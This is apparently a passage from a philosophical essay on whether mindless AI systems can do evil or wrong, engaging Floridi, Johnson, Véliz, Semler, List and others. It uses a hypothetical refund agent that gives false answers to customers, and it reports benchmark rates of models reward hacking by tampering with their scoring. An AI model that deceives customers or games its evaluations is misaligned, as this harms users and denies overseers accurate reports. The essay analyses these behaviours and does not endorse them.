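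The test is also very strict, because a single bad transition makes an action evil, however unlikely the transition or small the loss. This drops "severely" from the definition, unless the people who do the ranking restore it by treating small losses as no worse. By this standard, every email filter in use is evil, because each could send a wanted message to the spam folder.

### Setting a tolerance

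In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders relax the standard. They define a threshold function *T* that maps the values *x* of the observables at a given level of abstraction to another value. People agree on a tolerance *τ*, and the agent is good if *T*(*x*) ≤ *τ* and evil otherwise. For the email filter, *T* could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 2 percent, a filter that misfiles 15 messages in 1,000 is good and one that misfiles 25 is evil.

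Other agents have other functions. Floridi suggests that the hospital thermostat is good if patients' well-being stays close enough to the desired level, so *T* is the distance between the two. Even Menace can be evil, with a little contrivance. If a company sold a computer game with something like Menace as the opponent, and it kept losing for too long, players would find it too easy and the game might fail. The threshold would then be a limit on how many games Menace may take to stop losing. (It is hard to see severe damage to anyone in this example, except possibly the company.)

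Floridi's definition requires the agent to stay within the tolerance at all times, which is a problem when the tolerance is a percentage. A filter that misfiles the first message it receives has an error rate of 100 percent at that moment, so somebody has to decide how many messages to wait for before calculating the rate.

Suppose the retailer and its customers agree to calculate the refund agent's rate at the end of the month. The rate is then 5 percent by count (100 of 2,000 entitled customers) and about 7.7 percent by value ($9,200 of $120,000). If the tolerance is 6 percent, the agent is good by count and evil by value.

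One could also calculate a separate rate for each group of customers, in which case the agent is evil towards those who claimed $100 (9 percent) and good towards those who claimed $20 (1 percent). The retailer could also lower the rate by count without helping the hundred people who didn't get the right answer. If it sent the agent another 500 simple requests from entitled customers, and the agent answered them all correctly, the rate would fall to 100/2,500, or 4 percent.

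A percentage threshold also fits badly with the idea that evil belongs first to actions. With a tolerance of 6 percent by count, the refund agent could mislead 120 customers and remain good. The 121st false message would make it evil, although that message might do no more damage than the one before. The 2004 paper states that an agent is evil if some action violates the threshold, but only the messages together can violate a limit of 6 percent. If each of the first 120 messages damaged a customer severely and unnecessarily, a good agent would have performed 120 evil actions by the 2001 definition.

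### Cheating rates at two tolerances

The same thing happens with real measurements. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work or crossing a boundary they shouldn't. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated each model's rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

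OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal reports 4.1 percent for both of Anthropic's newest models in the test, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the highest rate, 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan publishes these rates without calling any model good or evil. But suppose that each instance of cheating does, or could do, the kind of damage Floridi and Sanders have in mind. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the two OpenAI models and the two Claude models are good, and the three Google models are evil. With a tolerance of 4 percent, the Claude models become evil too, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

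The measurements are also less exact than the formula. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which includes both tolerances. So even people who agreed on a tolerance of 4 or 5 percent could not be confident, from these tests, whether the model is above or below it.

An average over scenarios also hides how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20. An engineer could stop the first model from cheating by keeping it away from one kind of task, but the second would be much harder to guard against.

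The verdict also depends on what the percentage is measured against. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of attempts on average, but only 26.1 percent honestly. Cheated passes therefore made up 37.1 percent of all passes but 15.4 percent of all attempts. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the models as a group would be evil by the first measure and good by the second.

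The arithmetic in each of these cases is exact, but it depends on moral judgements that people make first, when they choose the observables, rank the outcomes and set the tolerance. Floridi accepts this at least for the tolerance, which he says human beings determine by ethical judgement. He thinks thresholds for human agents are only partly quantifiable and depend mostly on consensus. But that consensus might not include the refund agent's victims. The retailer has an obvious interest in using the rate by count, and a customer who lost $100 has no reason to accept any tolerance that the retailer chose alone.

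The method is still useful. If people settle on a measure and a tolerance before they see the results, they can't easily excuse a system afterwards just because they like it or it saves them money.

### Evil or just broken

Floridi and Sanders give a monitor restarting during surgery as an example of artificial evil. Most people would say that the monitor malfunctioned, and a critic could object that their account gives no way to distinguish an evil machine from a broken one.

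They can reply that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its makers or owners want from it, but whether it does evil depends on what happens to its patients. The refund agent kept conversations short and costs down, as the two firms wanted, but still damaged its customers. Ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, malfunctions but does no evil if it crashes before locking anything. The monitor both malfunctions and does evil.

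This is a good reply to the charge that the account confuses the two ideas, but a critic can still ask what "evil" adds to "dangerous". Floridi says that when artificial agents cause evil we can re-engineer them, which no more punishes them than building higher banks punishes a river. This comparison helps the critic, because we don't usually think a river is morally evil when it floods, and Floridi and Sanders themselves class floods as natural evil.

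They could separate the program from the river by pointing out that only the program learns from its interactions. That would work for a program that keeps learning while people use it, but it is less convincing for the refund agent, which had stopped learning before it dealt with its first customer.

Floridi and Sanders could also narrow the category. They already divide the damage people do by whether the person was responsible, and they could divide the damage machines do by whether it comes from normal operation or a breakdown. The monitor would then no longer count as artificial evil, but the refund agent still would, because it misled large claimants far more often than small ones throughout the month and no part of it had failed. The boundary would not always be clear, since engineers sometimes call a bad habit a model learned in training a defect, but it would match how people talk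 about machines better than the 2001 table does.

### Damage to data

Floridi and Sanders also defend what they call strong artificial evil, in which the victim is a program or data rather than a person. Their argument relies on the entropy ordering. If people can rank the states of a program as better and worse, an action can leave the program worse off, and they conclude that it is reasonable to give the program some moral standing. They compare this with environmental ethics, in which someone planning a road might consider its effect on a rock face as well as on the people and animals nearby.

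This is part of information ethics, a theory that treats everything that exists as an information object with some value of its own. Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, aimed to start a critical discussion of the theory, which had received little public attention despite its promise. The most obvious objection to the theory is that a spreadsheet can't be a victim of evil. Nothing bad seems to happen if you delete one that no one wants or will ever want.

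Floridi and Sanders reply to this example that people do the ranking, and they would not rank a computer as worse without the unwanted spreadsheet, so deleting it isn't evil. But this reply creates a problem for strong artificial evil. If deleting data is bad only when people value the data, then the victims seem to be the people. The step from ranking to moral standing is also doubtful, because a knife can be in a better or worse state, yet nobody does evil to it by letting it go blunt.

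One can reject strong artificial evil and keep the rest of the account. The refund agent's moral patients are its customers, so the calculation of 5 or 7.7 percent is the same whether or not the retailer's database has moral standing.

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, finds no convincing case that all information objects have intrinsic value, but thinks a modified theory could keep much of what Floridi wants. In this version, many inanimate things deserve respect because of the value they have, or could have, for people. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs would be a serious matter because of what they mean to the family, but clearing a temporary file would not. The modified theory can also cover a box of letters that nobody alive knows about, since somebody might one day find them and want to read them.

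## Whether evil without a mind amounts to wrongdoing

If the refund agent exceeds a tolerance that the retailer and its customers both accept, it is evil by Floridi and Sanders's definition. This doesn't necessarily mean that it did something wrong, because an earthquake is also an evil in the broad sense and does nothing wrong. Floridi thinks artificial agents differ from earthquakes because they are morally accountable for what they do, even though they are not responsible for it.

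### Accountable but not responsible

For Floridi, an agent is accountable for an action if it is the source of the action and the action can cause moral good or evil. To be responsible as well, it needs the right intentional states, and only a responsible agent deserves praise or blame. The refund agent could therefore be accountable for its false messages without deserving blame for them. Floridi thinks this distinction helps when no person is clearly at fault for some evil, because people can name the machine as its source instead of insisting on finding somebody to blame.

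Floridi considers the objections that artificial agents lack goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility. He easily answers the objection about goals, since engineers can build machines that pursue goals and get better at it.

He has two answers to the objection about intentional states. One is that we can't count on having access to an agent's mind, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. The other is that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could regard human beings as sources of good and evil even if they were described as zombies without feelings, knowledge or intentions.

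The answer about access to intentional states is weak. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) points out that nobody directly experiences another person's pain, yet pain is central to our moral judgements. Something can be hard to detect and still be relevant. Floridi also needs intentional states to tell who is responsible. If we can know enough about them for that purpose, lack of access is no reason to ignore them when we ask who is a moral agent.

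Floridi says that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are not deterministic. He says they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptive. But an agent can be unpredictable without choosing anything. If the refund agent picks its words partly at random, it could have told the 90 customers in the $100 group the truth, but only in the sense that the random numbers could have come out differently.

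Floridi takes the objection from responsibility most seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. He says that holding an agent responsible may be unfair, because it lacked information or had no alternative, or may make no sense, because it is the wrong kind of thing. The critics rely on the second reason and conclude that only something that could in principle stand trial is a moral agent. Floridi calls this a "juridical fallacy" because it reduces all moral prescription to assigning responsibility.

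### A child, a dog and Oedipus

Floridi supports the charge with three cases. Good parents judge and correct what small children do before the children are old enough to be responsible. People praise and reward search-and-rescue dogs for saving lives, but for the dogs the work is a game. Oedipus tries hard not to kill his father or marry his mother, but does both. Floridi considers him the source of the evil but not responsible for it, and thinks this tension makes the story a tragedy.

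Véliz (2021) rejects the separation in *Moral zombies*, arguing that morality is about evaluation and that to identify a moral agent as the source of an action is already to treat it as a fit target for praise or blame. That seems too quick. Parents who tell a two-year-old that biting is wrong know who did the biting, and they can judge the bite and stop it without thinking that the child deserves blame. Floridi is right that moral judgement involves more than deciding who is guilty.

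But none of his three cases shows that something without a mind can do wrong. Oedipus has a mind. He means to kill the man he meets on the road but doesn't know that the man is his father, so his ignorance is like that of the man who took the wrong coat. The dog presumably has a mind too, and it does something good that it had no duty to do. If it lost interest and lay down, the search would go badly, but few people would accuse the dog of doing wrong. The child is learning to follow rules, and the parents say "that's wrong" partly to teach the child.

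### What "wrong" adds to "evil"

Philosophers call good and bad "evaluative" categories and right and wrong "deontic" ones. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats right and wrong as properties of an agent's actions and holds that every action is one or the other, while things can be neither good nor bad. In its example of a moral choice, somebody could either buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. Buying the ticket might be neither good nor bad, but it is wrong if the buyer had a duty to give the money away. Otherwise it is right, meaning the buyer was allowed to do it.

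On this scheme, whether the refund agent's false messages are wrong depends largely on whether they are actions. If they are, they must be right or wrong, and they are hardly right.

"Wrong" also tells somebody what to do. If I call a lie bad, I may mean only that things would be better without it. If I call it wrong, I mean that the liar ought not to have told it. This suggests an argument against mindless wrongdoing:

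1. An act is wrong only if it breaches a duty that applies to whoever or whatever performs it.
2. A duty applies only to something that it can guide, meaning something that can grasp the duty and act on it.
3. A duty cannot guide a system that has no mind.
4. So no duty applies to a system that has no mind.
5. So nothing that such a system does is wrong.

The argument doesn't involve blame, so Floridi can't answer it by separating accountability from responsibility. But he could accept the whole argument and still call the refund agent a source of evil.

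The claim that duties apply only to what they can guide is plausible because a duty is supposed to make a difference to what somebody does, so there would be no point in a duty for staplers. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, quotes Jeff McMahan as saying that no moral constraint applies to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. But a duty only has to be able to guide someone in general, not on every occasion. Otherwise the man in the restaurant would have had no duty to leave the stranger's coat alone, since he didn't know it was a stranger's.

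### The landmine and the moral zombie

The critics of mindless morality have arguments for the other steps. Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers never act, because they fail the first of five conditions for action. The conditions are that the agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, that it does something outwardly, that the internal state causes what it does, that this has an effect, and that the effect falls on something that can be helped or harmed. Johnson allows that computers meet the last four. For instance, a program's internal state can cause it to turn off a life-support machine.

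On Johnson's account, computers lack the required internal state, which must be mental and include an "intending to act". Two men might have the same beliefs about a woman, the same desire to stop her and a gun within reach, but only one of them forms the intention to shoot. Johnson holds that this intention comes from the agent's freedom and that there is no morality without freedom.

Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral, however. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the designer meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson says the designer, artifact and user act together, and calls artifacts such as computer systems "moral entities" but not moral agents. Johnson applies this even to a program that learns for itself how to break into computers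 and plant worms. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but in Johnson's view that means only that they are taking a risk.

This describes the refund agent well. The developer rewarded short conversations, the retailer set a target for costs, and the false messages probably came from the combination. The argument is less convincing as proof that no computer could ever act by itself. Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and says we can't know whether unpredictability in computers resembles it in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but Johnson concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents.

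Véliz argues that duties can't guide anything that doesn't feel. A moral zombie would behave as a moral person does, giving to charity and protecting vulnerable people, but would feel no pain, guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks that a moral zombie could not be a moral agent and that algorithms resemble one in some of the tasks they perform. Suppose a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping. The weight of the bags is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no idea how aching arms feel and no desire to relieve them. In Véliz's view, acting for moral reasons requires the ability to value things, which in turn requires the ability to feel.

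The argument works better for some duties than for others. An agent that has never felt pain may be unable to understand fully why hurting people matters. But it's less clear that an agent needs to have felt anything to understand that a customer is entitled to a refund and that saying otherwise is false.

Véliz also mentions psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but feel no remorse or sympathy, as evidence that intelligence isn't sufficient for moral agency. But psychopaths do feel pain, so the ability to feel isn't sufficient for moral understanding either. They are also a problem for the argument from duty, because most people would say that a psychopath who kills for money does wrong, even without ever having understood what is so bad about killing.

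Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's main criticism of Floridi's method is that he moves from the claim that something counts as a moral agent at some level of abstraction to the claim that it really is one. Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't give it any understanding of what it decides. Floridi could reply that nothing is an agent apart from some level of abstraction, but then he would have to accept that a program can lose its agency because somebody read its code.

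Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri prefer to say that machines have a moral role, much as Brey calls them moral factors. A system that gets drivers to fasten their seat belts makes things better, as does an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending, and neither has to understand safety or justice to do so. Describing machines this way covers most of what people want to say about good and bad machines, and it leaves the term "moral agent" for those who can act on moral reasons.

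### A standard that anything can break

One could resist the argument from duty by denying that an act is wrong only if it breaches one of the agent's own duties. A chess program that moves a rook diagonally has broken the rules of chess, whether or not it can understand them. Perhaps an agent can likewise violate moral standards without being able to understand them.

Floridi encourages this comparison. He notes that chess has a single rating system for human and artificial players, and asks whether we could do something similar for conduct. As a test, he goes through the 1992 code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing. He finds that 15 of its 16 guidelines for ethical behaviour make sense for artificial agents. (The exception is the guideline about improving public understanding, which he isn't sure we can expect of human engineers either.)

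Some recent work on AI also defines moral failure as breaching a standard. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) sets out grounds for challenging a machine's decision. A challenge based on duty must show that the machine violated accepted standards or guidelines. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) counts a machine's violation of moral norms as moral badness "with or without the machine having moral agency". By this measure, people can judge the false refund messages wrong without knowing what was going on inside the model.

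Something can fall short of a standard without doing wrong. A car can fail an emissions test, and a bridge can carry less weight than regulations require. This is also true of moral standards such as honesty. A river that drowns people falls short of a moral standard against killing but does nothing wrong. If "wrong" means only that conduct didn't meet a standard, it no longer means that the agent ought to have acted differently.

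A consequentialist might instead say that an act is wrong if the agent could have done something with better results. This definition doesn't mention intentions, but it depends on what the agent could have done, so we need some way to tell which things have options. A landslide could have gone down the other side of the hill, but that wasn't an option it had. Johnson points out that even utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, give their advice to people who can choose how to behave. So the consequentialist can leave out the agent's motives, but probably not its ability to choose.

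### Correction as guidance

Floridi could instead accept that duties have to guide agents, and argue that correction guides a machine well enough. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes in telling combatants from noncombatants, so they need an internal state that prompts them to revise how they represent the world. The article calls this state "machine guilt" because it does for the robot some of what guilt does for a person.

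Altehenger and Menges (2024) make a related case in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. They think blaming a system can make sense even if the system isn't blameworthy, because blame has several useful functions, such as changing how its target behaves in future. People therefore have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

If responding to correction is enough to have duties, though, almost anything that learns has them. Menace's operator corrects it after every lost game, but it would be odd to conclude that Menace has a duty not to lose at tic-tac-toe.

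*Meta-ethics and AI* separates adjustment from moral reflection. It describes a military drone that gets better at not killing field medics and reporters during simulated training. The drone has become better at earning rewards and avoiding penalties, but it hasn't revised any moral views. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that designers can easily make a system respond to incentives or stop responding to them. People can also lose their moral capacities, through illness or injury, but an employer can't switch those capacities off at will.

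Language models are a harder case than Menace or the drone. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. But a customer who quotes the retailer's refund policy to the refund agent may well get a different answer in the next message, which looks a lot like persuasion from the outside. The model might also give way to a customer who made the policy up. That would be poor judgement, but human clerks who make the same mistake still have duties.

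Eggert would say that the resemblance isn't enough. Eggert discusses a thought experiment in which somebody in a closed room answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The answers might all be correct, but Eggert thinks complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while knowing what else one could have done.

How much weight this has depends on how far a duty must be able to guide an agent in order to apply to it. If a duty applies only to those who care about it for its own sake, the psychopath has no duty not to kill, and the killing for money wasn't wrong, which is very hard to believe. If it's enough that an agent recognises what a rule forbids and can hold back, duties apply to the psychopath and might apply to some language models too.

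This is the most promising reply to the argument, but the better a system responds to duties, the less reason there is to call it mindless. A system that recognises that a customer is entitled to a refund, and chooses its message for that reason, has something very like beliefs and aims. Altehenger and Menges limit their claim to systems that have states that represent the world, states that motivate, and the ability to act on both.

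The reply also helps the refund agent's case only a little, because the agent keeps a correction only until the conversation ends. If correction is what makes duties apply to it, it is at best an agent that must relearn the same duty with every customer.

### A verdict addressed to people

Calling conduct "wrong" may not always be a claim about the agent's duties. When a manager reads the logs and says "this is wrong", the manager may mean that the messages have to stop, the customers should get their money and somebody should apologise. The manager would then be judging the refund agent's conduct but telling people what to do. Floridi similarly argues that it is reasonable to prescribe action even where nobody is responsible.

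This explains why "wrong" seems to fit the false messages better than "malfunction". It also means the retailer can start repaying people before anyone has worked out who was at fault.

But on this reading the refund agent no longer does wrong in the sense that mattered. It only produces something that people have a duty to deal with, as a burst water main does. To explain why "wrong" fits the messages and not the water, we have to add that people set the model up to speak to customers for them. Johnson would agree, since that is her account of the landmine. So anyone who defends mindless wrongdoing in this way has mostly conceded the dispute, and uses the word "wrong" for something Johnson never denied. This reading is still a sensible way to understand the manager's remark.

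### Who wronged the customers

To wrong somebody is to breach a duty owed to that person, which Jonker (2020) calls a "directed duty" in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. If no duties apply to the refund agent, it owed the customers nothing and could not have wronged them.

Eggert raises the same problem about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. If violating a right means breaching a duty, and these machines have no duties, it is hard to explain how they could violate the rights of the people they kill. Eggert finds it inadequate to say that the victims just had bad luck, like somebody struck by lightning, because they had a right not to be killed, and people whose rights have been violated usually have a stronger claim to compensation than people who were unlucky.

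Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, which would solve the problem. Her view would also imply that McMahan's boulder can violate rights. Eggert suspects that the solution would need a new category of moral agency for machines, which could violate duties but not meaningfully fulfil them.

Explaining how the refund agent's customers were wronged doesn't require a new category. The retailer owed each of them a refund and presumably an honest answer. It failed to give a hundred of them an honest answer, so it wronged all hundred, just as it would have if a clerk had sent the messages. The retailer is a company and has no mind apart from its staff's, but duties can guide it because the staff can read a rule and change what the company does. This doesn't settle whether any employee is to blame.

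*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a more difficult case, in which a care home uses robots to help its residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe. One day a resident called Tom makes a request to the robot in an unusual way while somebody is mowing the lawn outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches Tom's shoulders and wrists.

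If everyone involved took proper care, whether anyone wronged Tom depends on what the home owed him. If it owed him only reasonable care, he suffered a harm but nobody wronged him. If it owed him a safe lift, the home wronged him although nobody was careless. Neither answer requires the robot to have duties. People may well disagree about which is right, but they would disagree in the same way about a hoist with no software.

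Future systems might be different. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that philosophers usually reserve duties for persons, and typically associate personhood with free will and phenomenal consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that systems that feel nothing could in principle meet its conditions for personhood. Porter thinks today's systems lack the agency that responsibility requires, but future ones might learn real concern for others and bear a small share of responsibility. A robot with real concern for Tom might wrong him by neglecting him, but it would hardly be mindless, so this would not be a case of wrongdoing without a mind.

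### Repair, quarantine and deletion

Floridi and Sanders also consider how to respond to an artificial agent that does evil. Societies mildly censure people who break accepted conventions, isolate them or, at the extreme, execute them. The corresponding steps for an artificial agent are to monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar options when it finds an infected file. Floridi suggests that agencies might one day police artificial agents.

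These steps are useful, but they probably do not censure the machine. Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because locking up something that doesn't value freedom takes nothing away from it. Altehenger and Menges, who are much more open to blaming AI systems, agree that retribution makes little sense here. Retribution has to harm its target, but current systems plausibly have no painful experiences, and it is hard to see which of their desires blame would frustrate.

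Suppose the developer retrains the refund agent and it never sends another false message. If a clerk had sent the messages and then reformed, there would still be something to settle with the clerk, such as an apology or a formal warning, but nothing is left to settle with the model. The remaining obligations, to repay the customers and apologise to them, belong to the retailer.

The choice among the three steps also looks like an engineering decision. If the messages stop once the retailer removes the cost target from the model's instructions, deleting the model would be wasteful, however many customers it misled. A punishment, by contrast, would have to be in proportion to what the agent did. And if other retailers use the same model, it isn't obvious what deletion would apply to. One retailer can remove its own copy, but only the developer could destroy every copy, including those that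 never misled anyone.

A retailer that withdraws the model and publicly explains why is expressing a moral verdict to its customers and staff. *AI and the second person standpoint*, which applies the philosopher Stephen Darwall's ethics to AI, argues that resentment addresses someone we expect to respond meaningfully. The model does not receive the retailer's announcement, so the retailer cannot expect it to respond.

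The Gradient's robots might be an exception, since machine guilt would be something inside the robot that a correction could act on. The refund agent has nothing similar that lasts beyond a conversation. A clerk has to understand a reprimand and decide to act on it to learn from it. But when the developer retrains the model, the numbers that determine its replies change, and the next customer gets a better answer.

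## Accounts that keep beliefs and aims but drop consciousness

Some philosophers think a machine could understand a reprimand and act on it without feeling anything. They agree with the standard account that only something with beliefs and aims can do wrong, but they think beliefs and aims can be functional states, which are states defined by their causes and effects. The belief that it's raining, for instance, might come from seeing wet streets and lead someone to take an umbrella.

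### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines that philosophers are helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, but nobody can make it conscious. She lists four capacities that moral agency seems to need and argues that the robot could have all four.

The robot must be able to act, so its beliefs, desires and intentions must cause what it does. Semler argues that these states often don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard without feeling any longing. Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, so these examples may not show that something that never feels anything could have beliefs. But Semler also points out that none of the most popular theories of belief requires consciousness. On these theories, believing something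 means representing it internally, behaving in ways that the belief makes sense of, or being in a state with the right causes and effects.

The robot also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Pain is a difficult one, because a robot that has never felt pain is missing part of the concept. Semler thinks it could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. He thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares such a robot to a blind person with a device that identifies colours. She can call the right things red, but she can't fully grasp how colours connect with moods. Rodogno thinks something without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person does have the concept of red, and can learn that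 blue calms people even if it doesn't calm her.

Responding to moral reasons involves noticing what matters morally, counting it for or against an action, and deciding differently when the reasons are different. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower path that would injure nobody. He has to both notice the bystander and count the injury as a reason against the quick path. Véliz holds that people who act on moral reasons feel the pull of those reasons, but Semler points out that we can follow our reasoning when we feel no pull, or when our feelings pull us the other way.

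Somebody could respond to reasons by following a rulebook without understanding it, so Semler also requires moral understanding. She adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which people who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. None of this obviously requires feeling. Some critics think moral understanding also requires sharing other people's feelings, and they cite psychopaths, who can work out what others feel without feeling it themselves. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality but be bad moral agents.

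A critic could still say that moral understanding requires some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler answers that we understand why it's wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone who makes this judgement has felt pain, so the example doesn't show that a robot could make it. Semler admits that nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative.

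She therefore ends by shifting the burden of proof. Suppose a zombie hurts somebody, knows it was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Those who deny that the zombie is responsible need to explain why the missing feeling matters so much. This demand is fair because the zombie knew what it was doing, like the car dealer and unlike the man who took the wrong coat. That knowledge seems to be most of what makes the dealer's lie wrong.

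### Beliefs that no member holds

Semler's example is an imaginary robot, while List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses real groups such as firms. He argues that organised groups already act on beliefs and aims of their own, although no group has experiences. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both.

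List argues that social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this is a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. This reason also counts against reading "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as shorthand for what its managers intend. There is no such reason to believe that the pedestrians on a street are a single agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

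List also cites formal results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a three-person board gives refunds only to customers who bought the item within a year, kept the receipt and returned the item undamaged. The board votes on each condition separately. When one customer applies, one member doubts only the purchase date, another only the receipt, and the third only that the item is undamaged. Each condition passes two to one, so the board concludes that the customer is entitled to a refund and can act on that belief by paying her, even though every member thinks she isn't entitled to one.

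To be fit to be held responsible, on List's account, an agent must meet three more conditions:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make these judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control needed to choose between its options.

A well-organised firm can meet all three. Its ethics committee can decide that a plan is wrong, and its managers can then drop it. List calls such firms "conversable", a word he borrows from Philip Pettit, because outsiders can challenge their actions with reasons and ask for reasons in return. He sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't be conversable too, though he doesn't claim that any existing system is.

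An obvious objection is that firms respond to reasons only because their staff do, and an AI system has no staff. List answers that what matters is whether the firm as a whole responds, by whatever mechanism, and that an AI system would need a different one. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison with firms shows only that an agent can have beliefs without having experiences of its own. It leaves open whether there could be a moral agent with no experience anywhere in it, so the case for the robot's moral agency still depends on Semler's argument.

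### The extension argument

Other philosophers have tried to reach a similar conclusion from the benefits of holding machines responsible. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, calls their reasoning the Extension Argument and finds its full form in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett:

1. No metaphysical difference between people and highly developed unconscious machines matters to moral responsibility.
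2. If there is no such difference, the consequences should determine whether we hold either of them responsible.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a type of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that type are responsible.
5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are morally responsible.

Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical events have only physical causes, so conscious experience as such never affects what anyone does. Bernáth thinks this reasoning conflicts with the rest of the argument. Hage and Dennett dismiss the widely shared intuition that consciousness matters to responsibility, because they think science has undermined it. But the second and fourth premises also rest on moral intuitions, and those are more disputed.

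They could reply that moral intuitions are generally reliable and that science overrides only this one. Bernáth answers that the scientific case would then have to be extremely strong, and philosophers still disagree about whether experience has effects. The same reasoning would suggest that experience doesn't exist, since physical explanations leave no more room for it to arise than for it to cause anything. That would be a problem for most consequentialists, who care about consequences because of how they feel to somebody.

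Bernáth's objection to the fourth premise is simpler and probably more damaging. Whether a driver was responsible for last week's crash depends on what happened up to the crash, not on whether blaming the driver now would do any good. He also doubts that anyone could establish the third premise, since philosophers can't even agree whether holding people responsible has good consequences.

None of this refutes Semler, who argues from what an agent can do, not from the benefits of blame. But Bernáth also gives two general reasons to think responsibility requires consciousness, and these apply to Semler's argument. One is that an unfeeling care robot might follow the rules of good care without understanding why they are good, which raises the dispute about moral understanding again. The other resembles Himma's argument from shame. Bernáth imagines somebody who agrees that you have good reason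 to be angry, feels nothing, and promises to act better in future. You might well wonder whether there was any point in blaming this person. Like Himma's argument, the example challenges Semler's claim that an unfeeling agent can be blameworthy, but not the claim that it can do wrong.

### Whether current models have beliefs and aims

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems aren't genuine agents. They think even a bacterium is an agent, because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. An AI system pursues objectives that people set, and a model like ChatGPT doesn't learn from its experiences in use. It also can't revise its basic values, so Formosa and colleagues compare it to a person whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. They leave open whether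 future systems could have a limited moral agency without consciousness.

Much of this is true of the refund agent, whose weights are fixed and whose aims came from two firms. But it doesn't follow that the agent has no functional beliefs or aims. A man who can't form new memories can still lie, and so can a clerk who has never questioned the company's cost target. Calling the behavior of trained models "pre-programmed" is also misleading. Nobody programmed the agents in Gray Swan's tests to tamper with whatever scored their work, though this doesn't show that they chose their own goals.

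Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a more recent case against language models. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are about things only in this sense. He also argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one partly at random, which commits it to nothing. On Keshet's view, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers just does more of this.

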